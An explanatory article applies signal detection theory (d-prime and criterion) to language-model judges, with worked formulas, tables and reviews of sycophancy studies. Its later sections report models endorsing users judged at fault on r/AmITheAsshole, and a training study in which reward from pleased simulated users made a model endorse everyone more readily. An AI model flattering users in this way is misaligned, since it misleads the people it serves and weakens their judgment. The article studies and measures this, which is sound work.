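# Using d-prime to separate a language model's readiness to endorse from its ability to notice errors

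## What is being measured when a model endorses a claim?

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how an observer chooses between two possibilities when the evidence is noisy, such as whether a faint tone sounded or whether an X-ray shows disease. It uses two measures: d-prime (d′) is how well the observer tells the two possibilities apart, and the criterion (c) is how much evidence the observer needs before saying "yes". Psychologists have used these measures to study people since the 1950s, and researchers have recently applied them to large language models.

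Language models now do a lot of checking, such as grading another model's answers, reviewing its code, or auditing its recommendations. The checking model endorses an item when it accepts it as correct. If it endorses 80 items out of 100, most of them may be correct, or the model may endorse nearly anything. The count alone can't distinguish these cases, which call for different responses. Factory inspection has a similar problem. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, describe quality-control inspectors who catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Usually the inspectors can still see the faults but have become less ready to report them. A remedy for that would not help an inspector who had stopped seeing the faults.

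### The test and its four outcomes

The basic test requires items that the tester already knows to be either correct or flawed, with one error in each flawed item. The tester shows the model one item at a time, without saying which kind it is, and records whether the model endorses it.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used about the simplest version of the test. He had language models answer "True" or "False" to each statement in sets of 748 matched pairs, one true and one false, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India". Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used a more practical task. A user asks for a restaurant that meets several requirements, an assistant recommends one that either meets them all or breaks exactly one, and a second model accepts or rejects the recommendation. The response need not be a literal yes or no, as long as a rule sorts every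 response into one of two categories. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had models choose among four verdicts on an answer about an image, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", then counted the lower two as rejection and the upper two as acceptance.

Each item is either correct or flawed, and the model either endorses it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. The numbers in the table are for a hypothetical model that judges 100 correct and 100 flawed items.

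| | Model endorses | Model does not endorse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct item** | Hit: 84 | Miss: 16 | 100 |
| **Flawed item** | False alarm: 50 | Correct rejection: 50 | 100 |

The terms "false alarm" and "miss" come from experiments on detecting faint signals. Here, a false alarm occurs when the model endorses a flawed item, so an error gets through. A miss occurs when the model rejects a good item, although the word suggests an overlooked error.

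Only two of the four cells can vary independently, because each row has a fixed total, so two rates are enough to summarize the table. The hit rate, H, is the share of correct items that the model endorses, here 84/100 or 0.84. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of flawed items that it endorses, here 0.50. The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F.

A test needs both items where the correct answer is yes and items where it is no. Wixted (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Signal Detection Theory*, imagines a person who studies 25 faces, later sees the same 25 again, and says "yes, I saw that one" to every face. The person could have an excellent memory or could be an amnesiac who says yes to everything, and only testing with faces that were not on the list can distinguish the two. Wixted calls testing one class alone a "surprisingly common mistake". Testing only items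 where the correct answer is no has the same problem. *GeoContext* (2026) asks models whether a photograph was taken within 150 metres of a named place, and notes that a model that always answers no gets a perfect score on the trials where the place is wrong, without any spatial judgment.

### Where the theory came from

Wixted traces the root idea to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that a sensation, such as the felt heaviness of a weight, varies from one occasion to the next because of random noise in the nervous system. The rate at which people confuse two weights therefore shows how far apart the sensations are. Fechner's subjects compared two things. In 1954 Wilson Tanner and John Swets applied this reasoning to the yes/no task, in which the observer judges one thing at a time. They drew on the work of radar engineers, who had faced the same problem of picking a signal out of noise.

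David Green and Swets gave the theory its standard statement in their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. The usual manual is *Detection Theory: A User's Guide* by Neil Macmillan and Douglas Creelman, now in its third edition (2022), with Michael Hautus as first author. Most of the recent papers on language models take their definitions from one of these books.

An early use of signal detection theory was to explain why radiologists disagreed. In 1949, L. H. Garland, a president of the Radiological Society of North America, pointed out that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the profession found this disturbing and mysterious until it emerged that part of the disagreement came from response bias, with some radiologists needing less evidence than others to call an X-ray positive.

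### From evidence to a response

The theory gets from an item to a response in three steps.

1. *Each item yields an amount of evidence.* The observer reduces the item to a single number, higher when the item looks more correct. Sometimes anyone can read this number. A psychologist who diagnoses attention deficit disorder whenever a child scores 10 or more on a checklist has the evidence (the score) and the bar (10) written down. More often the number is hidden inside the observer. Language models fall somewhere between, because a researcher can read off how much probability a model gives to each possible answer. Laubrock used the logarithm of the probability of "True" minus that of "False" as his measure of evidence. The calculation of d′ does not need this, however. It works from the counts in the table.

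2. *The evidence varies within each class.* Some correct claims look dubious, because they are obscure or badly worded, and some flawed ones look fine. Plot how often each amount of evidence occurs and the correct items form one hump, the flawed items another, lower on the scale. If the model can tell them apart only imperfectly, the humps overlap. In people, part of the spread comes from neural noise and wandering attention. A language model that runs without random sampling has almost nothing of that kind, so nearly all of its spread comes from differences between the items.

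3. *A bar turns the evidence into a response.* If an item's evidence exceeds the bar, the model endorses it, and otherwise not. H is then the part of the correct hump that lies above the bar, and F is the part of the flawed hump above the same bar.

The simplest version of the theory, the equal-variance model, assumes that both humps are normal distributions (bell curves) with the same standard deviation. In this version, d′ is the distance between the centres of the two humps, in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the humps coincide, and the language model endorses flawed items as often as correct ones. The criterion c is the distance of the bar from the midpoint between the two centres, in the same units. A negative c puts the bar below the midpoint, which means a readiness to endorse, and a positive c puts it above. The equal-variance assumption can fail. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal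 Detectors*, found unequal variances in every language model he tested.

Lowering the bar raises both H and F, so neither rate measures ability by itself. Wixted compares two people in a memory test. One says "old" to 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones, the other to 98% of the old and 50% of the new. Both have a d′ of 2.0, so their memories separate old faces from new equally well. The second person makes three times as many false alarms, and so looks like a much worse witness, only because their bar is a full standard deviation lower.

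### The formulas and a worked example

The formulas need one function, z, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. It turns a rate into a position on the evidence scale. A rate of 0.50 corresponds to the centre of the bell curve, so z(0.50) = 0. A rate of 0.84 gives z = 0.99, about one standard deviation above the centre, and a rate of 0.16 gives −0.99. Any spreadsheet will compute it (in Excel the function is NORM.S.INV). Then:

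d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Both formulas follow from the picture of the two humps. If the flawed hump is centred at 0, the correct hump at d′, and the bar is at k, then the share of the flawed hump above the bar gives z(F) = −k, and the share of the correct hump above it gives z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) cancels k and leaves d′, so the result doesn't depend on where the bar is. The criterion c is the bar's distance from the midpoint, d′/2, so c = k − d′/2, which equals −[z(H) + z(F)]/2.

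Now the imaginary model from the table. It endorsed 84 of 100 correct items and 50 of 100 flawed ones.

- z(H) = z(0.84) = 0.99
- z(F) = z(0.50) = 0
- d′ = 0.99 − 0 = 0.99, or about 1.0
- c = −½(0.99 + 0) = −0.50

The centres of the two distributions are therefore about one standard deviation apart. The threshold for endorsement is half a standard deviation below the midpoint between them, at the centre of the distribution for flawed items, so the model endorses half of those items.

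A d′ score can be converted to the probability that a randomly drawn correct item has more evidence in its favour than a randomly drawn flawed one. Stanislaw and Todorov do this by dividing d′ by the square root of 2 and taking the share of the normal curve below the result. A d′ of 0 gives 50% (chance), the imaginary model's d′ of 1.0 gives 76%, and a d′ of 2 gives 92%. The model can therefore partly distinguish flawed items from correct ones, but it still endorses a great many flawed ones.

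A rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite z value, so analysts adjust the counts slightly before they calculate.

### Counting rejections, and other traps of notation

Many studies of model judges focus on catching errors, so rejection is a natural choice for the positive response. A "hit" is then a flawed item that the model rejects, and a "false alarm" is a correct item that it rejects. Counted this way, the same 200 responses give a hit rate of 0.50 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16.

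- d′ = z(0.50) − z(0.16) = 0 + 0.99 = 0.99
- c = −½(0 − 0.99) = +0.50

Counting rejections instead of endorsements as "yes" responses always leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c, because z(1 − p) = −z(p) for any rate p. The distance between the two distributions does not depend on which response the analyst calls "yes", but a low bar for endorsing is a high bar for rejecting.

Chen and colleagues treat rejection as the positive response, so in their paper a negative c means a readiness to reject. If endorsement is the positive response instead, the 99% hit rate that they use to explain their convention becomes an F of 1%, and their 58% false-alarm rate becomes an H of 42%. Cai and colleagues define acceptance as the "yes" response, although they write both formulas in terms of rejection rates. Their formula for c has no minus sign in front, which exactly offsets the switch from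 acceptance rates to rejection rates, so their c of −0.5 means the same as in the worked example.

Other differences have no such justification. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) noted that some authors leave the minus sign out of the formula for c, which reverses its meaning. *Sensitivity index d'*, a MATLAB function by Böckmann-Barthel (2026), gives positive values to a readiness to say yes, but cites Stanislaw and Todorov, whose formula gives negative ones. In a single article, Wixted's text assigns c = −1 to the observer who says yes too readily, while his printed formula omits the minus sign and would give that observer +1. If a model endorses more than half of the correct items and more than half of the flawed ones, c must be negative under the convention used here. A positive value means that someone has flipped a sign or counted rejections instead of endorsements.

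The word "sensitivity" is even more confusing. Psychologists use it for d′, but in medicine and machine learning it means the true-positive rate, also called recall, which is H. *GeoContext* states this equivalence, and Chen and colleagues warn that they mean d′, not recall. "Discrimination" is a safer name for d′, because a model that endorses every item has a recall of 1 but no ability to tell good items from bad.

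### The endorsement rate is not the criterion

It is tempting to skip all this and treat the share of items that a model endorses as the measure of its readiness to endorse. The two are related, but the share also depends on d′ and on how many of the items were correct to begin with. If p is the proportion of correct items in the test, then:

endorsement rate = p × H + (1 − p) × F

The next table keeps the criterion fixed at −0.5 and lets the other two quantities vary.

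| d′ | H | F | Rate, 10% correct items | Rate, 50% correct items | Rate, 90% correct items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 53% | 67% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 37% | 62% | 87% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 24% | 57% | 90% |

The endorsement rate runs from 24% to 90%, and c is the same in every row. The row for d′ = 2 is the example in Stanislaw and Todorov's first figure. That observer has the same criterion as the imaginary model but says yes less often on an even mix (62% against 67%), because better discrimination removes more false alarms than it adds hits. Models with different criteria can also have the same endorsement rate. A model with a d′ of 3 could endorse 67% of an even mix, but only with a c of about −1.1, a much lower bar relative to the midpoint.

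The value of c depends on which items are in the test, but changing the proportion of correct items does not by itself change c, since H and F each come from one class of item. Suppose the tester of the model with d′ = 1 swaps the flawed items for blatant ones, whose hump lies one standard deviation further down. The bar stays where it was. F falls from 0.50 to 0.16, d′ doubles to 2, and c goes from −0.5 to 0, because the midpoint between the humps has moved down to the bar. The model has not changed, yet it no longer counts as ready to endorse. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) make this objection to comparing criteria across benchmarks in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, because with ordinary right-or-wrong labels each benchmark has its own zero. Comparing c between two models, or between two prompts, is sound only when both face the same items.

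The wording of the question also affects the answer. Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a given tool was wise, then reversed the question so that "No" meant approval. In four of the sixteen models they tested this way, most of the apparent caution about the tool turned out to be a preference for the word "No". Laubrock found that answers often changed with the order of the two options in the prompt. A value of c therefore describes a model together with a prompt and a set of items, and it is risky to treat it as a trait of the model that holds across tasks.

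## How can a high endorsement rate go with no discrimination at all?

A language model has no discrimination when it endorses flawed items exactly as often as correct ones. This can happen at any endorsement rate, whether 95% or 10%. Since d′ = z(H) − z(F) and z is strictly increasing, d′ is zero if and only if H equals F.

The theory gives the same answer when it runs the other way, from d′ and c to the rates. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the equal-variance model as two formulas:

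H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position on the evidence scale back into a rate. When d′ = 0, both formulas reduce to Φ(−c), so moving the bar changes only how often the model endorses. With the bar at c = −1.64, the model endorses 95% of everything, and at c = +1.28 it endorses 10%.

### Three constructed models

Suppose three models each judge 100 correct and 100 flawed items. The first, a rubber stamp, endorses nearly everything. The second, a blanket rejecter, endorses almost nothing. The third, a lenient checker, endorses nearly all the correct items and half of the flawed ones.

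| | H | F | d′ | c | Correct items among those endorsed | Flawed items among those rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rubber stamp** | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | −1.64 | 95 of 190 (50%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| **Lenient checker** | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.64 | −0.82 | 95 of 145 (66%) | 50 of 55 (91%) |
| **Blanket rejecter** | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | +1.28 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 90 of 180 (50%) |

The rubber stamp and the lenient checker each endorse 95 correct items and reject 5, so only their responses to flawed items distinguish them.

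The blanket rejecter is easier to mistake for a good model because it looks strict. It catches 90 of the 100 flawed items, while the lenient checker catches only 50. But it also rejects 90 of the 100 correct items, so rejecting nine items in ten at random would give the same result.

The last two columns show how informative each model's responses are to someone who relies on them. By Bayes' rule, an endorsement multiplies the odds that an item is correct by H/F, so the odds don't change when H equals F. The lenient checker's endorsement raises the odds modestly, by a factor of 1.9, while its rejection cuts them to a tenth (0.05/0.50). If 90% of the items it checks are correct, an endorsed item is correct 94% of the time and a rejected one only 47% of the time. With the rubber stamp, both figures stay at 90%.

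However, d′ can be above zero even when a model endorses nearly everything, because the same gap between the two endorsement rates produces a larger d′ near 100% than near 50%. A model that endorses 99% of correct items and 95% of flawed ones has a d′ of 0.68, while one that endorses 52% and 48% has a d′ of only 0.10, although the gap is four points in both cases. At 99%, the estimate of d′ is imprecise because it depends on a handful of responses.

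Real models sometimes give nearly every item the same answer. Laubrock also had models judge whether a person or an AI had written a text, telling them in one condition that 20% of the texts came from an AI and in the other that 80% did. In 24 of 72 comparisons, the model gave the same answer to nearly every text under both conditions.

### What a rate on flawed items establishes

Much of the research on endorsement concerns sycophancy, language models' tendency to agree with or flatter their users too much. Researchers often measure it only on items where agreement would be wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested eleven models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Their 2025 preprint of the same title reported 50%.

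The headline figure covers three kinds of prompt, which support different conclusions. One set contains 3,027 requests for personal advice, which have no answer key. From the counts in the preprint, the models endorsed the user's action 87% of the time on average, and human advisers did so 39% of the time on the same questions, a gap of 48 percentage points. We can't tell whether the models endorsed *too* often, because nobody recorded how many of the users had acted reasonably. Cheng and colleagues say they meant to describe how common endorsement is, without defining what a model ought to do.

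These percentages also leave out most of the replies. Cheng and colleagues counted only replies that explicitly affirmed or rejected the user's action, because their human annotators could not reliably sort the rest. This excluded 57% to 86% of each model's replies to the advice questions. For the statements about problematic actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, GPT-5's rate of 57% is based on 502 of about 6,400 replies. GPT-5 explicitly endorsed the action in about 4% of all its replies. The comparison with people mostly holds when every reply is counted, with only two of the eleven models falling below the human rate on the advice questions.

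The other set, the most useful for signal detection, contains 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on whether they were in the wrong. Each model had to answer with one of the forum's two verdicts, so there were no ambiguous replies to remove. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases, compared with 0% for people. The human figure is 0% by construction, because Cheng and colleagues chose only posts that the forum had judged to be the poster's fault. The 51% is therefore a false-alarm rate, and the set provides no hit rate to compare it with.

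A false-alarm rate of 51% still matters, because it means the model would have told about half of the posters whom the forum blamed that they were not to blame. Cheng and colleagues also had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a model instructed either to take the user's side or to find the user at fault. People who got the agreeable version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. An undeserved endorsement could do this damage whether the model cannot recognize fault or recognizes it and endorses anyway.

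A language model with any d′ could produce the 51%, because the equal-variance model gives one equation, z(F) = −d′/2 − c, with two unknowns. If d′ is 0, the language model is close to tossing a coin for every post and would also side with only 51% of blameless posters. An F of 0.51 also fits a d′ of 1 with an H of 0.85, or a d′ of 2 with an H of 0.98. As with the factory inspectors, the remedy depends on d′. The language model with a d′ of 2 needs a higher bar for endorsement, but a higher bar would only make the one with a d′ of 0 reject more posters, whether or not they were to blame.

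### What the blameless posters add

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, has the missing half of the data. It tested eight of the same eleven models on 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged at fault and 2,000 whose writers it had cleared. The paper counts a verdict of "at fault" as the positive response, so its false-negative rate is F, and one minus its false-positive rate is H. It does not report d′ or c, but both can be calculated from H and F. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the table sorts them by F.

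| Model | F | H | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.99 | +0.42 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.72 | +0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.48 | +0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 0.86 | 1.23 | −0.46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.45 | 0.85 | 1.16 | −0.46 |
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.95 | 1.59 | −0.85 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.98 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.42 | −0.60 |

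All of these models can tell at-fault posters from others to some degree, with d′ values from 0.42 to 1.59. A good part of the endorsement that at-fault posters received therefore came from the models' threshold for endorsing.

The ranking by F is also a poor guide to the ranking by d′. Mistral 7B endorsed fewer at-fault posters than GPT-4o (37% against 52%), but it also blamed 44% of the people who had done nothing wrong, while GPT-4o blamed 5%. GPT-4o separated the two groups far better than any other model in the table, but it was also the most ready to endorse. Gemini had by far the lowest false-alarm rate, but its d′ was in the middle of the group, and Cheng and colleagues describe it as tending to find fault too often.

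The same data show that judging a remedy by F alone can be misleading. Cheng and colleagues tried adding a request for direct advice, even if critical, to the prompt. For Llama 4 Scout, F fell from 0.34 to 0.08, but H also fell, from 0.62 to 0.23, so the model now blamed about three-quarters of the blameless. Its d′ barely changed, from 0.72 to 0.67, while c rose from about 0 to about 1.1. In all six models for which they report this instruction's effect, F fell and d′ moved by no more than about 0.12.

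One-sided rates remain common in newer work. *SyPS* (2026), which measures how much a model's sycophancy changes with the wording of the prompt, treats a high endorsement rate on at-fault posts as "directly problematic". That is a fair judgment about harm, but the paper also treats a lower rate as generally better, so a model that blamed every poster would get a perfect score of zero. That model would also score perfectly on the paper's main measure, the average difference between a model's responses to different wordings, because its verdict would never change.

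*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares replies from chat and programming interfaces. Three of its four measures use only 1,000 posts whose authors were at fault. The fourth pairs 1,000 posts by blameless authors with the same conflicts told from the opposing side. If the opposing party was at fault, these pairs contain both classes and could supply both H and F. But the study's measure is the share of pairs that meet its criterion for sycophancy, which is again a single number.

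### Training that lowers the bar for everyone

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, measured both rates while deliberately making a model more agreeable. They trained it with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's replies and makes high-scoring ones more likely. A second language model played each simulated user and reported how the user felt at the end of the conversation, which set the score. Some of the simulated users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong.

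A model can please validation-seekers by endorsing them while staying candid with everyone else, or by endorsing everyone more readily. To find out which happens, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on populations with 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers and kept everything else fixed. The 24.6% share is the default in RLVER, the training environment they adapted. They did ten training runs, one at 12% and three at each other share. The model never saw what a user privately wanted.

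They then tested each trained model on 500 at-fault and 500 blameless posts from r/AmITheAsshole. The model wrote a free-form reply to each post, and two judge models from different families, Qwen3.6 and Gemma-4, classified the reply. A reply counted as an endorsement if it told the poster they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Neutral replies counted as non-endorsements. A hit is an endorsement of a blameless poster, and a false alarm is an endorsement of an at-fault one.

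Because the results depend on these labels, Zhang and colleagues had two people label 150 of the replies without knowing the hypothesis or which model had written them. The two agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On the 132 replies where they agreed, the two judge models matched their labels 97% and 96% of the time. A warm tone was usually not enough for a judge to label a reply an endorsement. Each judge gave that label to only 7 of the 52 warm replies that named the poster's fault.

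The model's endorsement of at-fault posters stayed at its starting rate of about 34% when training included no validation-seekers, and rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10 points added to their share of the training population. Endorsement of blameless posters rose too. The next table gives the resulting changes in c and d′ when that share is 50 points higher, with 95% confidence intervals where the paper reports them.

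| Test condition | Measure | Qwen3.6 judge | Gemma-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post alone | c | −0.46 (−0.57 to −0.32) | −0.69 (−0.85 to −0.48) |
| Post alone | d′ | +0.12 (+0.06 to +0.19) | +0.06 (−0.03 to +0.19) |
| Post with a request for honesty | c | −0.54 | −0.72 |
| Post with a request for honesty | d′ | +0.15 (+0.04 to +0.23) | +0.13 (+0.03 to +0.22) |

The criterion fell a long way, while discrimination, if anything, rose slightly. Zhang and colleagues had decided in advance to call a change in d′ negligible if its whole interval lay within 0.2 of zero. Two of the four intervals fail that test because their upper ends are above 0.2.

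According to the Qwen3.6 judge, the untrained model endorsed 61% of blameless posters and 34% of at-fault ones, which gives a d′ of 0.69 and a c of +0.07. With the changes of −0.46 in c and +0.12 in d′, the two formulas at the start of this section give endorsement rates of 79% for blameless posters and 50% for at-fault ones. A test of only at-fault posters would have shown a rise from 34% to 50%, which could equally have come from a model that still endorsed 61% of blameless posters and whose d′ had fallen to 0.28.

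Asking for honesty barely reduced the rise in endorsements. The endorsement rate for at-fault posters rose by 11 points when they asked to be told directly if they were in the wrong and by 13 points when they didn't, averaged over the six runs at the 24.6% and 50% shares. The untrained model had hardly responded to the request either, so training had little protection to remove.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower bar to two limits on what the model could learn from its conversations. First, a user's opening message revealed little about what the user wanted. Guessing the goal from it gave a balanced accuracy of 63%, where 50% is chance. Second, the training method compares several conversations with the same simulated user and reinforces the better-scoring ones, but the model rarely challenged the user, so there was seldom a candid conversation to reinforce. Endorsement then became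 more common even among users who did not want it, rising during training from 71% to 92% for those whose private goal was to reflect or analyse.

Several checks suggest that the user mix is the cause. Models trained with more validation-seekers drifted further from the original model overall, but among models that had drifted equally far, those trained with a larger share of validation-seekers still endorsed more. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the user's feelings with an overall rating of the conversation from a model that did not know the user's goal. The effect shrank from 17 points to 13 under the Qwen3.6 judge. This check is limited because the rating model could still read the user's pleased or displeased reactions.

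Standard benchmarks showed almost none of the change. On Cheng and colleagues' measure of emotional validation, the trained models scored about the same as before or lower, because the measure counts a warm reply as validating even when it points out the poster's fault. On a widely used test of factual sycophancy, the trained Qwen models scored within about 4 points of the original.

### When the user states the goal

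Zhang and colleagues repeated the training at the 24.6% share, but this time the model could read the user's goal, either in its instructions or in the user's first message. The model learned to vary its endorsements according to that goal. When the stated goal was validation, it endorsed both at-fault and blameless posters at a rate of 0.96 or more in every run and under both judges. When the poster had some other goal, it endorsed at-fault posters less often than the original model did, by 5 to 33 points depending on the run and the judge. A test that mixed posters with different goals would average these two behaviours and so would not accurately describe either one.

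This is the closest the study comes to a model that endorses everyone regardless of fault, but its d′ is not necessarily zero. Neither the paper nor its appendices give a d′ or a c for this case, and "0.96 or more" is too imprecise to calculate either. If both rates were exactly 0.96, d′ would be 0. If the model endorsed 96% of at-fault posters and 499 of the 500 blameless ones, d′ would be about 1.1, higher than the original model's. Zhang and colleagues conclude only that endorsement tracked fault no more closely after the training than before.

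The difference affects how to fix the model, but it hardly matters to a user who has done wrong and wants validation, because the model will endorse them either way. Since the model can still tell the two kinds of poster apart, Zhang and colleagues recommend controlling the criterion when users' goals are hidden, for example by adding simulated users who reward the model for challenging them. They have no tested fix, and their attempts to penalize unwarranted endorsement directly gave different results from one training run to the next.

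### How far the result reaches

The controlled experiments used one main model and one family of simulated users. Zhang and colleagues repeated the 50% condition with Llama-3.1-8B and found a rise of 18 to 22 points among at-fault posters who asked for honesty. But one Llama model rose by 6 points without any validation-seekers in its training, so the user mix cannot explain the whole rise. Qwen3.6 both played the users and judged the replies, so the Gemma-4 and human labels are important. Real users may reward flattery more or less than simulated ones do.

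Some evidence comes from models that other groups had already trained for empathy and released. Compared with their original versions, five of the six usable models more often endorsed at-fault posters who asked for honesty. Zhang and colleagues had predicted this increase for two specific models, and only one clearly showed it. The comparisons are also observational, since the released models differ from their originals in much more than the mix of users.

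A Reddit forum's verdict determines whether a poster counts as at fault. Cheng and colleagues, who assembled the posts, took the top comment as the verdict and call it an imperfect proxy. They cite earlier work showing that the forum clears posters disproportionately often, and also critics who find it too harsh. Wrong verdicts bring H and F closer together because they put some posts in the wrong class. If 10% of the verdicts in each class were wrong, the lenient checker's rates would change from 95% and 50% to about 90% and 55%, and its d′ would drop from 1.64 to 1.20 even though the model had not changed. The d′ values of about 0.7 in this study may therefore understate how well the models tell the two classes apart. The comparison between training runs is more reliable because every run used the same posts and verdicts, although wrong verdicts would also have made a real fall in d′ look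 smaller.

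## What does a single accuracy figure hide?

Accuracy is the share of items that a model judges correctly, and it is the usual way to report how good a model judge is. It combines H and F into one number. If p is the share of correct items in the test, then:

accuracy = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

The first term counts the correct items that the model endorses, and the second counts the flawed items that it does not.

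Suppose 90% of the items are correct. The rubber stamp, which endorses 95% of correct and flawed items alike, has an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. A careful checker endorses 80% of the correct items and 10% of the flawed ones, which gives it a d′ of 2.12 and a c of +0.22. Its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.81. The rubber stamp scores five points higher even though it cannot tell correct items from flawed ones, and a model that endorsed every item would beat both with 90%.

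On a test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect items, the careful checker scores 85% and the other model scores 50%. When 85% of the items are correct, the other model scores higher, even though neither model behaves any differently.

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report the extreme case, in which every item has the same right answer. Some tasks in an earlier version of their benchmark asked a judge to pick the better of two candidates, and the better one always came first, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect. They have since rebuilt the benchmark.

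### How the bar changes accuracy

Accuracy also depends on the bar. Lowering a high bar raises accuracy until the extra false alarms, weighted by 1 − p, cancel out the extra hits, weighted by p. In the equal-variance model this happens at:

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

When half of the items are correct, the c that maximizes accuracy is 0. For the careful checker on a test with 90% correct items, it is −2.20/2.12, or about −1.03. At that c, H is 0.982, F is 0.489 and accuracy is 93%. Accuracy has risen twelve points with no change in d′, but the checker now endorses nearly half of the flawed items instead of a tenth. Tuning a judge's prompt for accuracy on a test where most items are correct may therefore make the judge more lenient.

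A model told what share of the texts are AI-written should adjust accordingly its threshold for labeling a text as AI. In Laubrock's authorship test, the stated share was either 20% or 80%. These differ by 2.77 in prior log-odds, and an ideal observer would shift its answers by the same amount. Models with only pretraining shifted by less, while most of the versions trained further as assistants shifted by more.

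### Balanced accuracy, F1 and kappa

Balanced accuracy averages the model's accuracy on correct items and its accuracy on flawed ones, so p drops out:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (H + 1 − F)

Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2, where J is H − F, which statisticians call Youden's J, so the two measures carry the same information. For any model that can't tell correct statements from incorrect ones, balanced accuracy is 0.5 and J is 0.

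Balanced accuracy still depends on the model's bar for endorsing, c. In the equal-variance model, balanced accuracy is ½ × [Φ(d′/2 − c) + Φ(d′/2 + c)]. For a given positive d′, it peaks at c = 0, where it equals Φ(d′/2). A model with a d′ of 2 can reach 84%, but with a c of −1.5 it gets only 65%. A model with a d′ of 1 and a c of 0 gets 69%, so it ranks higher even though its d′ is half as large.

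The reason is that H − F, unlike d′, treats a percentage point as worth the same near 100% as near 50%. Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026), in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, simulated memory experiments in which two conditions had identical discrimination but different bars. H − F often showed a significant difference in discrimination that did not exist. They also found that H − F and percent correct made up 24% of the measures in their review of 253 memory articles. (In their simulations d′ had the same problem when the two humps had unequal variances.)

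The table compares these measures for the rubber stamp, the careful checker, and the careful checker with its bar lowered to c = −1.03. The percentages are the share of test items that are correct.

| Measure | Rubber stamp, 50% | Rubber stamp, 90% | Careful checker, 50% | Careful checker, 90% | Lower bar, 50% | Lower bar, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
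| F1 for correct items | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| F1 for flawed items | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| H − F | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| d′ | 0 | 0 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (here, the share of endorsed items that are correct) and recall (here, H). It leaves out the flawed items that the model rejects. When 90% of items are correct, the rubber stamp scores 0.92 on F1 and the careful checker scores 0.88. If the tester instead counts flawed items as the positive class, the same responses reverse the ranking, with 0.07 for the rubber stamp and 0.49 for the careful checker.

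Cohen's kappa handles the rubber stamp better. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance, given how often the model endorses items and how many are correct, so it is zero whenever H = F. But the careful checker's kappa falls from 0.70 to 0.40 when the share of correct items rises from 50% to 90%, and at 99% it would be 0.07. A low kappa on a lopsided test may therefore be due more to the mix of items than to the model.

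### Choosing between two judges

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that developers should select judges by balanced accuracy. They start from a common use of judges, comparing how often two systems behave well. If a share x of a system's answers is correct, the judge endorses a share F + (H − F)x of all that system's answers. Suppose one system is right 70% of the time and another 80%. The careful checker endorses 59% and 66% of their answers, so the ten-point difference shrinks to seven. The rubber stamp endorses 95% of the answers from both. A judge multiplies the real difference by H − F if its error rates are the same for both systems. A judge that favours answers from its own model family does not meet this condition.

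In one of their cases, two real judges assessed 1,000 responses, 83 of which violated a policy. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and passed 85% of the acceptable responses. Judge B caught 57% and passed 92%. B had the higher accuracy, 90% to 85%, but A had the higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%. A judge that never flagged anything would have been 92% accurate, better than either.

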